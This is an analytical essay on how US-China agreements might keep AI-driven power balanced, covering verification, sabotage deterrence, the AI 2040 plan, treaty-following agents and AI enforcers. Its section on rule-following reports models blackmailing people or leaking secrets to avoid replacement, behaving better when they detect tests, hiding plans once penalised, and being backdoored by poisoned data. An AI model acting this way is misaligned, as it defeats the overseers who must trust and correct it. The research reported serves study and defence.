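G ≤ L × δ/(1 − δ)

G is what a country gains immediately by breaking the deal, and L is what it loses in every later year because cooperation has ended. The discount factor, δ, is how much the country values a benefit arriving next year, as a fraction of the same benefit now. The right-hand side adds up all the later losses. If breaking the deal would gain a country 10 units now and lose it 2 in every later year, it keeps the deal as long as δ is at least 83%. If inspectors catch only half of such violations, δ must be at least 91%.

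The deal therefore depends on each side seeing the other's capabilities and caring enough about the future, and on no single step being decisive. Suppose a secret AI project would let the United States defeat China before China could respond. China could then never impose the loss L. The United States would get more than its agreed share in every later year, so caring about the future would make the violation more attractive. It would face the one-off gamble between keeping its share and trying to take everything. Either government might also strike first for fear that the other was about to.

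### What arms inspectors could see

In 1972 the first SALT agreement froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers. Each side counted the other's launchers by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. But satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, and the agreement did not limit warheads. Both countries put several warheads on each missile, and their arsenals kept growing. The START treaty of 1991 limited warheads too and let inspectors visit bases. Both countries had met its limits by the end of 2001.

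The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, also signed in 1972, restricted missile defences. A country that could shoot down most incoming missiles might risk attacking first, so the two powers agreed to stay vulnerable to each other. In 1983 the United States spotted a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the treaty. It complained for six years before the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States could safely wait that long because one radar would not have enabled the Soviet Union to win a war.

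These treaties did not last. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Russia suspended New START, the successor to START, in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026.

Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity, but an outsider cannot see which algorithms they run, much as satellites could not see warheads. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describes workable ways to verify some AI agreements but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI weapons. Two governments might therefore keep their data centres in balance but lose track of each other's robot armies. Research could improve inspection before anyone signs a deal. For example, IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends building a fully verifiable data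 centre.

A halt in AI development may be easier to verify than balanced development between rivals. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. Inspectors could treat any very large training run as a violation without judging whether it kept the two sides level. But a halt postpones the question of how to divide wealth and power, which the rivals would have to settle if they resumed development.

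### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

States might prevent a decisive step even without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is relatively easy, so a state that expects it has little reason to try.

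The name comes from mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers hold back because each could destroy the other even after being attacked. But a nuclear power retaliates after an obvious attack, while a state that relies on sabotage has to recognise a dangerous AI project before it is finished. A critic of *AI 2040* points out that radar can detect a missile launch within minutes. The warning sign of a dangerous AI would be more like a tentative conclusion from experts who disagree with each other.

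According to Longterm Wiki, critics at MIRI, RAND and IAPS doubt that states could observe each other's projects well enough, and worry that unclear red lines could lead to escalation. Supporters reply that states already have these incentives and could use them as a basis for verification. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a defence of the proposal, adds that even a state with superintelligence would find it hard to overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. If so, rivals would have more time to respond to an AI breakthrough. But a government that was unsure whether its deterrent would hold might still sabotage a harmless project, and its rival might retaliate.

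### Could one side simply outgrow the other?

A country could also upset the balance by outgrowing the others, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). AGI would let a country turn its output into more workers (AI systems and robots), which would produce still more output, so growth could keep speeding up. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

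In his simplified model, a country that starts with output Y₀ has this output after t years:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

The constant k determines how fast growth speeds up. At any moment the growth rate is k times current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. Suppose one trading bloc starts with 60% of world output and grows by 10% a year, while the rest of the world starts with 40% and so grows by 6.7%.

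| Years from the start | Larger bloc's output | Everyone else's output | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

If both blocs grew exponentially at the same rate, the larger bloc's share would stay at 60%. The formula gives infinite output in the tenth year, so physical limits would have to slow the growth before then.

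The larger bloc must start with more than half of world output, since otherwise the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States produces only about a quarter, but with its allies it already produces more than half. The bloc must also be willing to cut trade that helps others keep up, even though no country can currently make advanced chips alone.

Davidson is most convinced by the objection that other countries could copy the leader's technology. They could take machines apart, learn from AI services they had bought, or spy. American AI companies would also want to sell to foreign factories, which have most of the world's workers and machines. Davidson therefore thinks the leader could probably outgrow everyone else only through a large, coordinated effort to stop this. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that leaks would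 fall sharply once AI systems had replaced the human staff who know the secrets. That would make algorithms harder to copy, but anyone could still take apart a robot the leader had exported.

Davidson also considers a country that seizes unclaimed resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that dominated the solar system would dominate economically too. If a country with 60% of world output could take only 60% of these resources, its lead would not grow but could become permanent. If a modest lead let it take more than 90%, the race into space would give it a decisive advantage. Davidson does not know which is more likely. To keep growth balanced, the two sides would therefore have to limit economic growth and expansion into space as well as weapons, or share enough technology for the smaller side to keep up.

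### The bargain in *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project has designed the most detailed version of such a deal. In *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace existing ones through sales records and power use, which the project estimates could find 98.5% of them. The governments move these chips to data centres that both sides audit, then raise the limit on AI capabilities at the same time and rate. 80,000 Hours notes that the world economy would still double roughly every year, so the two governments confine the fastest growth to zones that both can monitor.

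*AI 2040 transparency plan*, one of the scenario's supplements, recommends publishing almost all AI research, including code and experiments. The trained models would stay inside secure data centres, which could send out only about a megabyte of data per second so that the models would be hard to steal. Anyone could pay to run experiments there. Companies would have less reason to race for better algorithms if competitors saw every discovery immediately, and companies in other countries could catch up.

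Secret projects could use the published research too. The project's rough guess is that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to them, compared with 14% if researchers worked in sealed sites. The project accepts this leakage because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects. According to *Introducing Plan A*, a government that hid the remaining 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive lead.

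The plan would make power much more plural, mainly by giving up most of America's lead. The supplement predicts that leading AI companies and much of the US executive branch would oppose it. Davidson gives the shares of the world's AI computing power in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*:

| | Before the deal | In 2040 under the plan |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 35% |
| China | 8% | 20% |
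| Everyone else | 12% | 45% |

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

In *AI 2040*, the United States and China deter violations by putting their new data centres within each other's reach. China's are in Canada and America's are in Mongolia, according to the scenario text quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. Each country's chips would also need regular coded messages from the other to keep running. If the deal collapsed, both sides would lose their data centres, which the project calls mutually assured compute destruction.

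Davidson worries most about the chips that inspectors can see. The plan holds back software while the world keeps building data centres, so anyone who broke the deal could combine better software with an enormous stock of chips. He fears this could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster. The project estimates that ten times as much computing power would make the explosion about five times as fast.

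| If the deal collapses in | Computing power compared with 2030 | A one-year intelligence explosion would take |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 times | 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours |

By 2040, a single secret step might therefore be decisive despite the inspectors. If they took three days to notice it, the violator might already have built superintelligence or copied its improved model somewhere safe.

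Even if China noticed in time, it might not want to retaliate. In a nuclear standoff, fear of retaliation stops the first attack. Under this plan, China would have to destroy American data centres knowing that it would lose its own. Both countries would then rely on chips they had stored before the deal, and China's computing power would fall from about half that of the United States to a tenth. China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots to stop the United States from quickly rebuilding, and the United States could do the same to China, which would wreck most of the physical economy. Davidson suggests that AI systems might have to carry out the threat without human approval.

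Retaliation is even harder when more countries are involved. If Europe also had advanced AI and kept some of its data centres within China's reach, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy those.

Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, accepts that building more data centres is a good idea only if inspection and the threat of destruction are both reliable. Davidson would start by limiting hardware and allowing slow progress in software, because governments could add chips later but would hate to destroy them. However, software is easier to steal, and the AI systems his plan produced might be harder to understand. The plan still fits balanced growth better, because a violation would take longer to become decisive.

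### Who decides what counts as a violation?

The plan has no fixed procedure for settling disagreements. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning while it works. Chinese regulators think the method is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until they agree to a ban. In general, governments ban practices that most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider unsafe.

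*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that inspection and retaliation only help powerful countries bargain with better information. A real agreement should narrow what they can demand, as the World Trade Organization's dispute rules are meant to do. Governments may also refuse to give a rival the power to shut down their economy until they know how disputes would be settled. If China came to depend less on AI chips than the United States did, it could gain by destroying both countries' chips over an unrelated quarrel.

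One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better procedure. He argued that open research and the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation even if governments had to handle each dispute as it arose. That is a fair defence of the plan as a way to slow AI development, but balanced growth also requires both sides to agree on which acts call for a penalty. Otherwise, the penalised country may see the penalty as a new violation and retaliate.

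### Deals that come up for renewal

A series of 20-year deals might appeal to leaders who are unsure what their country will value later or whether to trust their AI advisers. But each expiration date could restart the race for a better bargaining position and would weaken the threat of retaliation that deters both sides from cheating.

Suppose a country would gain 10 units by breaking a 20-year deal, then lose 2 in each remaining year, and that it values all years equally. It gains overall by breaking the deal once fewer than five years remain. But if both sides expect the deal to collapse after year 15, that becomes the real deadline, so the country gains by breaking the deal after year 10. By the same reasoning, both sides would then expect the deal to collapse after year 10, then after year 5, and finally at the start. Real governments may not reason this far ahead, and the hope of a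 new agreement gives them some reason to behave well, but they would still trust each other less as the deadline approached.

A review date is safer than an expiry date. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed its main members to call a review conference after 30 years, but its terms stay in force unless they are changed, and nobody has called one. New START, by contrast, had a fixed end date and could be extended only once. A deal on AGI could follow the Antarctic Treaty and keep the existing shares until both sides agreed to change them. The stronger side could still threaten to leave, but it couldn't wait for the deal to lapse.

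### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The talks announced in September 2026 have produced none of the inspections or limits that balanced growth would need. The United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, set up a channel for reporting incidents, and sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House did not say when the incident channel would start, which incidents it would cover, or what each side would disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

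Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry described the dialogue as covering the risks and benefits of AI. President Trump told reporters that the United States led by at least a year and would not slow down. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said. The stronger side behaves this way in Forethought's model, in which China would have to offer the United States a larger share to get it to settle early.

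## Could AI systems hold their owners to a deal?

As AI systems take over the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, governments could build them to refuse orders that break a treaty. They could also build systems that automatically punish a breach or are strong enough to prevent one.

| Mechanism | What someone builds | What the other side has to trust | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
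| Agents that refuse | AI workers that disobey orders to break the treaty | That all the important agents refuse, and that their replacements will too | The owner uses other agents, or the agents find a loophole |
| Self-penalties | A system that damages its own country if that country defects | That the system works and its owner can't switch it off | The owner disables it, or it fires by mistake |
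| A joint enforcer | An AI-controlled force stronger than either country | That neither country has a secret way to control it | Someone captures it, or it misjudges a violation |
| Enforcers on space probes | An AI in every new colony that stops a few grave violations | That the rules are narrow and will stay narrow | All the copies share a flaw, or nobody can change a bad rule |

### Agents that refuse to break the law

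O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that AI agents should serve their owners loyally but refuse illegal orders. They define agents as systems that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. They call loyal agents that would follow illegal orders "AI henchmen", and warn that a government staffed by henchmen would be much more prone to tyranny. The threat of a lawsuit is a weak safeguard in government, because immunity rules often protect officials and the state. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want governments to give agents official power only after verifying that they obey the law even when told not to.

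Human agents already have to obey the law when they act for an employer, and they are accountable for breaking it, as *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains. AI models can now read laws in ordinary language, whereas lawyers once assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. Supporters remain cautious, and in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) call law-following AI only "plausibly desirable".

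Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, apply the idea to agreements between states. Before accepting a goal or taking an action, an agent would:

1. look for anything in its goal or plan that might breach the treaty;
2. find the relevant provision and consider what it could plausibly mean;
3. consult other international law or a tribunal's rulings if the text is unclear;
4. estimate the chance of a breach and compare it with the risk that the treaty allows;
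5. refuse, or go ahead.

Suppose the United States had promised China a tenth of its AI services. The AI agents running American data centres would keep supplying them even if ordered to stop. This promise would be fairly easy to check, because China would soon notice if the services stopped. A ban on certain AI research inside government networks would be much harder to check, because a breach might stay hidden for a long time.

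Maas and Olasunkanmi think that agents without such limits would make treaties less reliable than they are now. Unlike human officials, these agents would have no conscience, no career to protect and no fear of prosecution, and they would be less likely to tell a journalist. They might also break a treaty to help their government without being told to, and the government could then truthfully deny having ordered the violation. In experiments that Maas and Olasunkanmi cite, people who delegated tasks to AI behaved less honestly, and machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than humans did.

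A government could get around the agents by sending its illegal orders to another department or a private company whose agents had no such limits, so the treaty would have to cover all capable agents in the country. Even then, a government could divide a forbidden project among many agents, giving each one only a step that looked legal. It could also train a new model that didn't follow the treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi consider requiring treaty-following models to build only treaty-following successors, but the models might need so much authority and network access that they would become dangerous themselves.

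### Who decides what the treaty means?

The agents could interpret the treaty themselves using the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which words take their ordinary meaning in light of the treaty's purpose. But government lawyers usually look for a reading that favours their client, and each government would probably want its agents to do the same. If a treaty limited "new" data centres, American agents might count a rebuilt one as old while Chinese agents counted it as new.

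Small risks would also add up. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 decisions a year, 1% of them are legally doubtful, and the treaty lets it act whenever it estimates the chance of a breach at 5% or less. Even if its estimates are accurate, it could break the treaty up to 50 times a year.

A tribunal with human judges could give both sides the same answers. It could rule on hypothetical cases in advance, so that agents would rarely have to guess. But its rulings might drift away from what the governments intended, and a country that disliked them could try to stop the tribunal from working. The United States blocked new appointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which left it unable to hear appeals from December 2019. A treaty would need to specify what agents should do if no judge could answer them.

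Governments could also corrupt the evidence that agents read. How countries apply a treaty affects what it means, so a government might flood the internet with false accounts of its own and others' conduct. Maas and Olasunkanmi point to a pro-Russian network that published as many as 10,000 articles a day, apparently to influence AI models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated its false stories at least a third of the time. Agents could be limited to an authenticated archive, but the two sides would then have to agree on what goes into it.

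### Systems that punish their own side

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes AI systems that would damage their own country if that country broke the deal. Such a system might restrain even a country that no rival could punish. Suppose the United States could take all 10,000 units of future resources, has promised half to China, and values every unit equally. It would gain nothing by breaking the promise if the system then destroyed at least 5,000 units. If the system had only an 80% chance of detecting the breach, it would have to destroy at least 6,250. If the United States had promised only a tenth and detection were certain, destroying 1,000 units would be enough.

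Each country could also let an AI retaliate against the other, even when retaliation no longer benefited its owner. The paper compares this to Dead Hand, a Soviet system for launching nuclear missiles if an attack had killed the country's leaders. An AI could respond far more proportionately, with a small penalty for a small violation. Delegating the decision would also remove the doubt about whether a government would destroy its rival's data centres if that meant losing its own.

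But a system that punishes automatically can punish by mistake. If it had a 1% chance of misfiring each year, it would have a 63% chance of misfiring at least once in a century. A third country might fake a violation to set it off. The owner might also move its wealth out of the system's reach before breaking the deal.

China would also have to believe that a system on American soil would act against the United States. Inspectors might watch a convincing demonstration and still miss a hidden switch that could turn the system off. The paper acknowledges that the two governments would still have to verify the machines that were supposed to control their conduct, even if they no longer had to verify that conduct directly.

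### What if each side could read the other's program?

Game theory shows how much governments could gain by solving this problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, two parties each decide once whether to keep a deal or break it, without seeing the other's choice. The numbers below measure how much each party values each result.

| | China keeps the deal | China breaks the deal |
|---|---|---|
| **US keeps the deal** | 3 each | US 0, China 5 |
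| **US breaks the deal** | US 5, China 0 | 1 each |

If China keeps the deal, the United States gets 5 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If China breaks the deal, the United States gets 1 by breaking it too and 0 by keeping it. Breaking the deal is better in both cases, and the same is true for China, so both break it and get 1.

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz let each player submit a program that reads the other's program and then chooses for the player. Suppose both submit this rule: "If the other program is identical to this one, keep the deal. Otherwise, break it." Both programs keep the deal, and each side gets 3. If the United States submits anything else, China's program breaks the deal and the United States gets at most 1. Neither side can gain by changing its program, so they cooperate without a court or any future dealings. Tennenholtz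 proved that programs can make any feasible outcome stable in this way, as long as it gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself.

This rule is brittle, because a single extra space would make two programs different. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) offers a more flexible rule. With a small probability, say 5%, the program keeps the deal. Otherwise it simulates what the other program would do against it, and does the same. Two programs of this kind always keep the deal, even if different people wrote them. A program that always broke the deal would average only 1.2 against one of them.

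For AI systems to bind governments in this way, several things would have to be true:

- Each government can examine the system that will actually run, and its rival can't replace it afterwards.
- What inspectors can read is enough to predict what the system will do.
- The system controls the decision, so leaders can't break the deal by other means.

Tennenholtz assumed a shared computer that runs both programs, which settles the first point. The United States and China have nothing like it.

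Inspection wouldn't have to be perfect to deter cheating. In the table's example, a government that submitted a disguised program would gain only if it had more than a 50% chance of fooling the other side. With the logarithmic preferences in Forethought's model, it would need a chance of about 85% to gain from breaking an even split, if the only penalty for getting caught were a return to an even race.

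Reading an AI model is the harder requirement. Two governments could confirm that they had the same model by comparing digital fingerprints of its parameters, much as Tennenholtz's programs compare their text. But a match wouldn't show them how the model would behave, because a large model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read the way they can read Tennenholtz's rule.

### How reliably do AI systems follow their rules?

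AI developers' own reports show models breaking clear instructions. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested leading models from several developers in simulated companies. Some models blackmailed people or leaked secrets when they faced replacement, even after being told directly not to. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) reports that the model sometimes took risky actions without asking its user's permission when doing computer tasks.

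In 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research ran an experiment that came close to testing a treaty-following agent. They trained two models to recall and reason about rules against covert action before acting. Covert rule-breaking fell about thirtyfold in their tests but did not disappear. The models also broke the rules less often when they recognised they were being tested. An agent that behaved this way could pass inspections and still break the treaty at other times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, finds that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

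Reading an agent's written reasoning would help only if that reasoning showed why it made its choices. *Mind The Gap* (2026) points out that the treaty-following proposal assumes an AI can reflect on a legal question and decide to refuse. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe experiments by the lawyers Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis in which models correctly explained how to identify a rule of customary international law but did not follow that method. Other researchers found that penalising models for writing down plans to misbehave could teach them to misbehave without writing the plans down.

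Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that people cannot read a human judge's mind either, and instead assess her by whether her decisions are consistent. Two governments could likewise test an agent on thousands of cases and accept it if its answers satisfied both. Such testing seems reasonable for routine disputes, but it is much weaker evidence of how the agent would respond to an order to seize everything, which it would meet once, in circumstances no test could fully reproduce.

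### Can a rival check which AI is running?

Outsiders can sometimes tell that a company is running a different model from the one it advertises. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) compared 31 commercial versions of Meta's openly available models with the originals and found that 11 gave measurably different answers. But the researchers had the originals and could ask as many questions as they needed, and a government would have neither advantage with a rival's secret military AI.

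Finding out what developers trained a model to do usually takes more access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. This is encouraging for governments willing to open their systems to each other, but parameters and training data are the secrets a leading country least wants to share.

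Even with full access, inspectors might miss a back door, such as a phrase that makes the agent ignore the treaty. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in 2025 that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple back door in models of very different sizes. A government that trained its own agents could insert such documents, and inspectors would have to find them among billions of others.

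Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest several checks, including secure hardware that confirms a model's parameters haven't changed. Another check would require agents to connect to a certified server, which would compare random samples of their legal judgements with those of an independent AI. These checks could confirm that a data centre was running the approved model, but the country could have other data centres that they didn't cover. Governments would therefore still need the power monitoring and human inspections that balanced growth requires.

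On this evidence, treaty-following agents could already add some protection to a deal that people also monitor. But they are far too unreliable to replace human monitoring when a single failure could decide who controls everything.

### An enforcer stronger than either side

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* also suggests that the United States and China could jointly build an impartial military, controlled by AI and strong enough to deter either country from breaking the deal. This force would follow terms the two countries had fixed beforehand, whereas a jointly owned AGI project would still leave people to decide how to use the AI. Each country would have to trust the design, so both would examine it before switching the force on.

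A world police force has never been feasible, partly because everybody would want to control it. The paper argues that this might matter less for an AI enforcer, whose aims could in principle be easy to verify and impossible to tamper with. But a back door in the enforcer would be far more valuable than one in a treaty-following agent. A country that secretly controlled the enforcer would gain a decisive strategic advantage from a system its rival had helped to fund.

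The enforcer would also have to keep pace with the countries it polices. Suppose it starts with 200 units of strength and each country has 100. If the countries double their strength every year while the enforcer grows by 50%, after three years each country will have 800 units and the enforcer will have 675. The treaty would have to give the enforcer a fixed share of all new resources or let it limit the countries' growth.

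If the enforcer mistook an accident for an attack, somebody would need to stop it. An off switch that either government could use alone would let a guilty government escape punishment. If both had to agree to use it, they could correct a mistake that hurt them both, but a government might refuse to correct one that hurt only its rival. The paper's author is "fairly unsure" whether any of these mechanisms would make a great-power deal possible, though more hopeful than not. The author also says leaders may find them too strange or untested to use.

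### An AI enforcer on every space probe

Forethought extended this idea to other stars in August 2026. If someone conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, so punishment from a distant capital would come too late. Forethought cites an observation that historical empires held together when messages took up to about three months to arrive. So it wants every probe that leaves the solar system to carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman". The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's minimal state, which protects people and property and does little else.

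The nightwatchman would hold a decisive strategic advantage inside the new colony. It would stop colonists from seizing other people's stars, destroying the universe or causing astronomical amounts of suffering, and it would block any further probe that didn't carry a copy of the nightwatchman. Otherwise, the colony would govern itself. Colonists could also ask it to enforce contracts with people in other star systems, which would make value trade possible between parties who could never check on each other.

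This would give someone who owned two galaxies much better protection against someone who owned five million. But the enforcers would have to be extraordinarily reliable. Forethought says that the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, should ideally be far below one. With one enforcer for each of the 2 × 10^21 stars within reach, each enforcer's lifetime chance of failure would have to be far below one in 2 × 10^21.

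Copies of one design could also share a flaw. Suppose any design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. If every colony used the same design, there would be a 1% chance that all were exposed. With ten independent designs, a flaw in one would expose only a tenth of the colonies, but the chance that at least one design was flawed would rise to almost 10%. If a single rogue colony could destroy everything, using several designs would make that disaster more likely.

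Forethought also worries that a strict code could stop moral and social progress forever, while a loose one would let dangerous people evade it. The enforcers would probably have to watch every large factory in a star system, which some people would find incompatible with freedom or privacy. Forethought would limit the surveillance to what is needed to prevent the gravest harms, and the enforcers might switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. Forethought would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the enforcers would apply only the narrow code.

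### Would power still be plural?

An AI that applied a fixed, narrow code could help keep power divided, because a small country could refuse a large one without fearing an attack. But the AI would still hold overwhelming force, so whether power stayed divided would depend on who could change its instructions and how much it had to decide for itself.

An AI enforcer would have little to decide when applying a rule against entering another owner's star system. To prevent astronomical suffering, it would have to judge which minds can suffer and how much, and people disagree deeply about both. Whoever trained the enforcer would then settle a moral question for everyone. Forethought also considers having it collect taxes to pay for shared projects, which would make it more like an ordinary government.

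Forethought would let legitimate authorities update the code, for example after a universal vote to add a prohibition, but it leaves open who would vote and how. Simple majority rule would leave minorities unprotected, but if every major group had to consent, any one of them could block the correction of a serious mistake. The expansion of space would eventually stop updates from reaching very distant colonies.

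Treaty-following agents are less dangerous in this respect because each country would keep its own, so if one country's agents were flawed, the others could still resist. They also give weaker protection, since their owner may be able to replace them. Countries could combine the two approaches by building a joint enforcer and keeping enough force to resist it if it went wrong. But a country strong enough to do that could also resist a sound enforcer when it wanted to break the deal.
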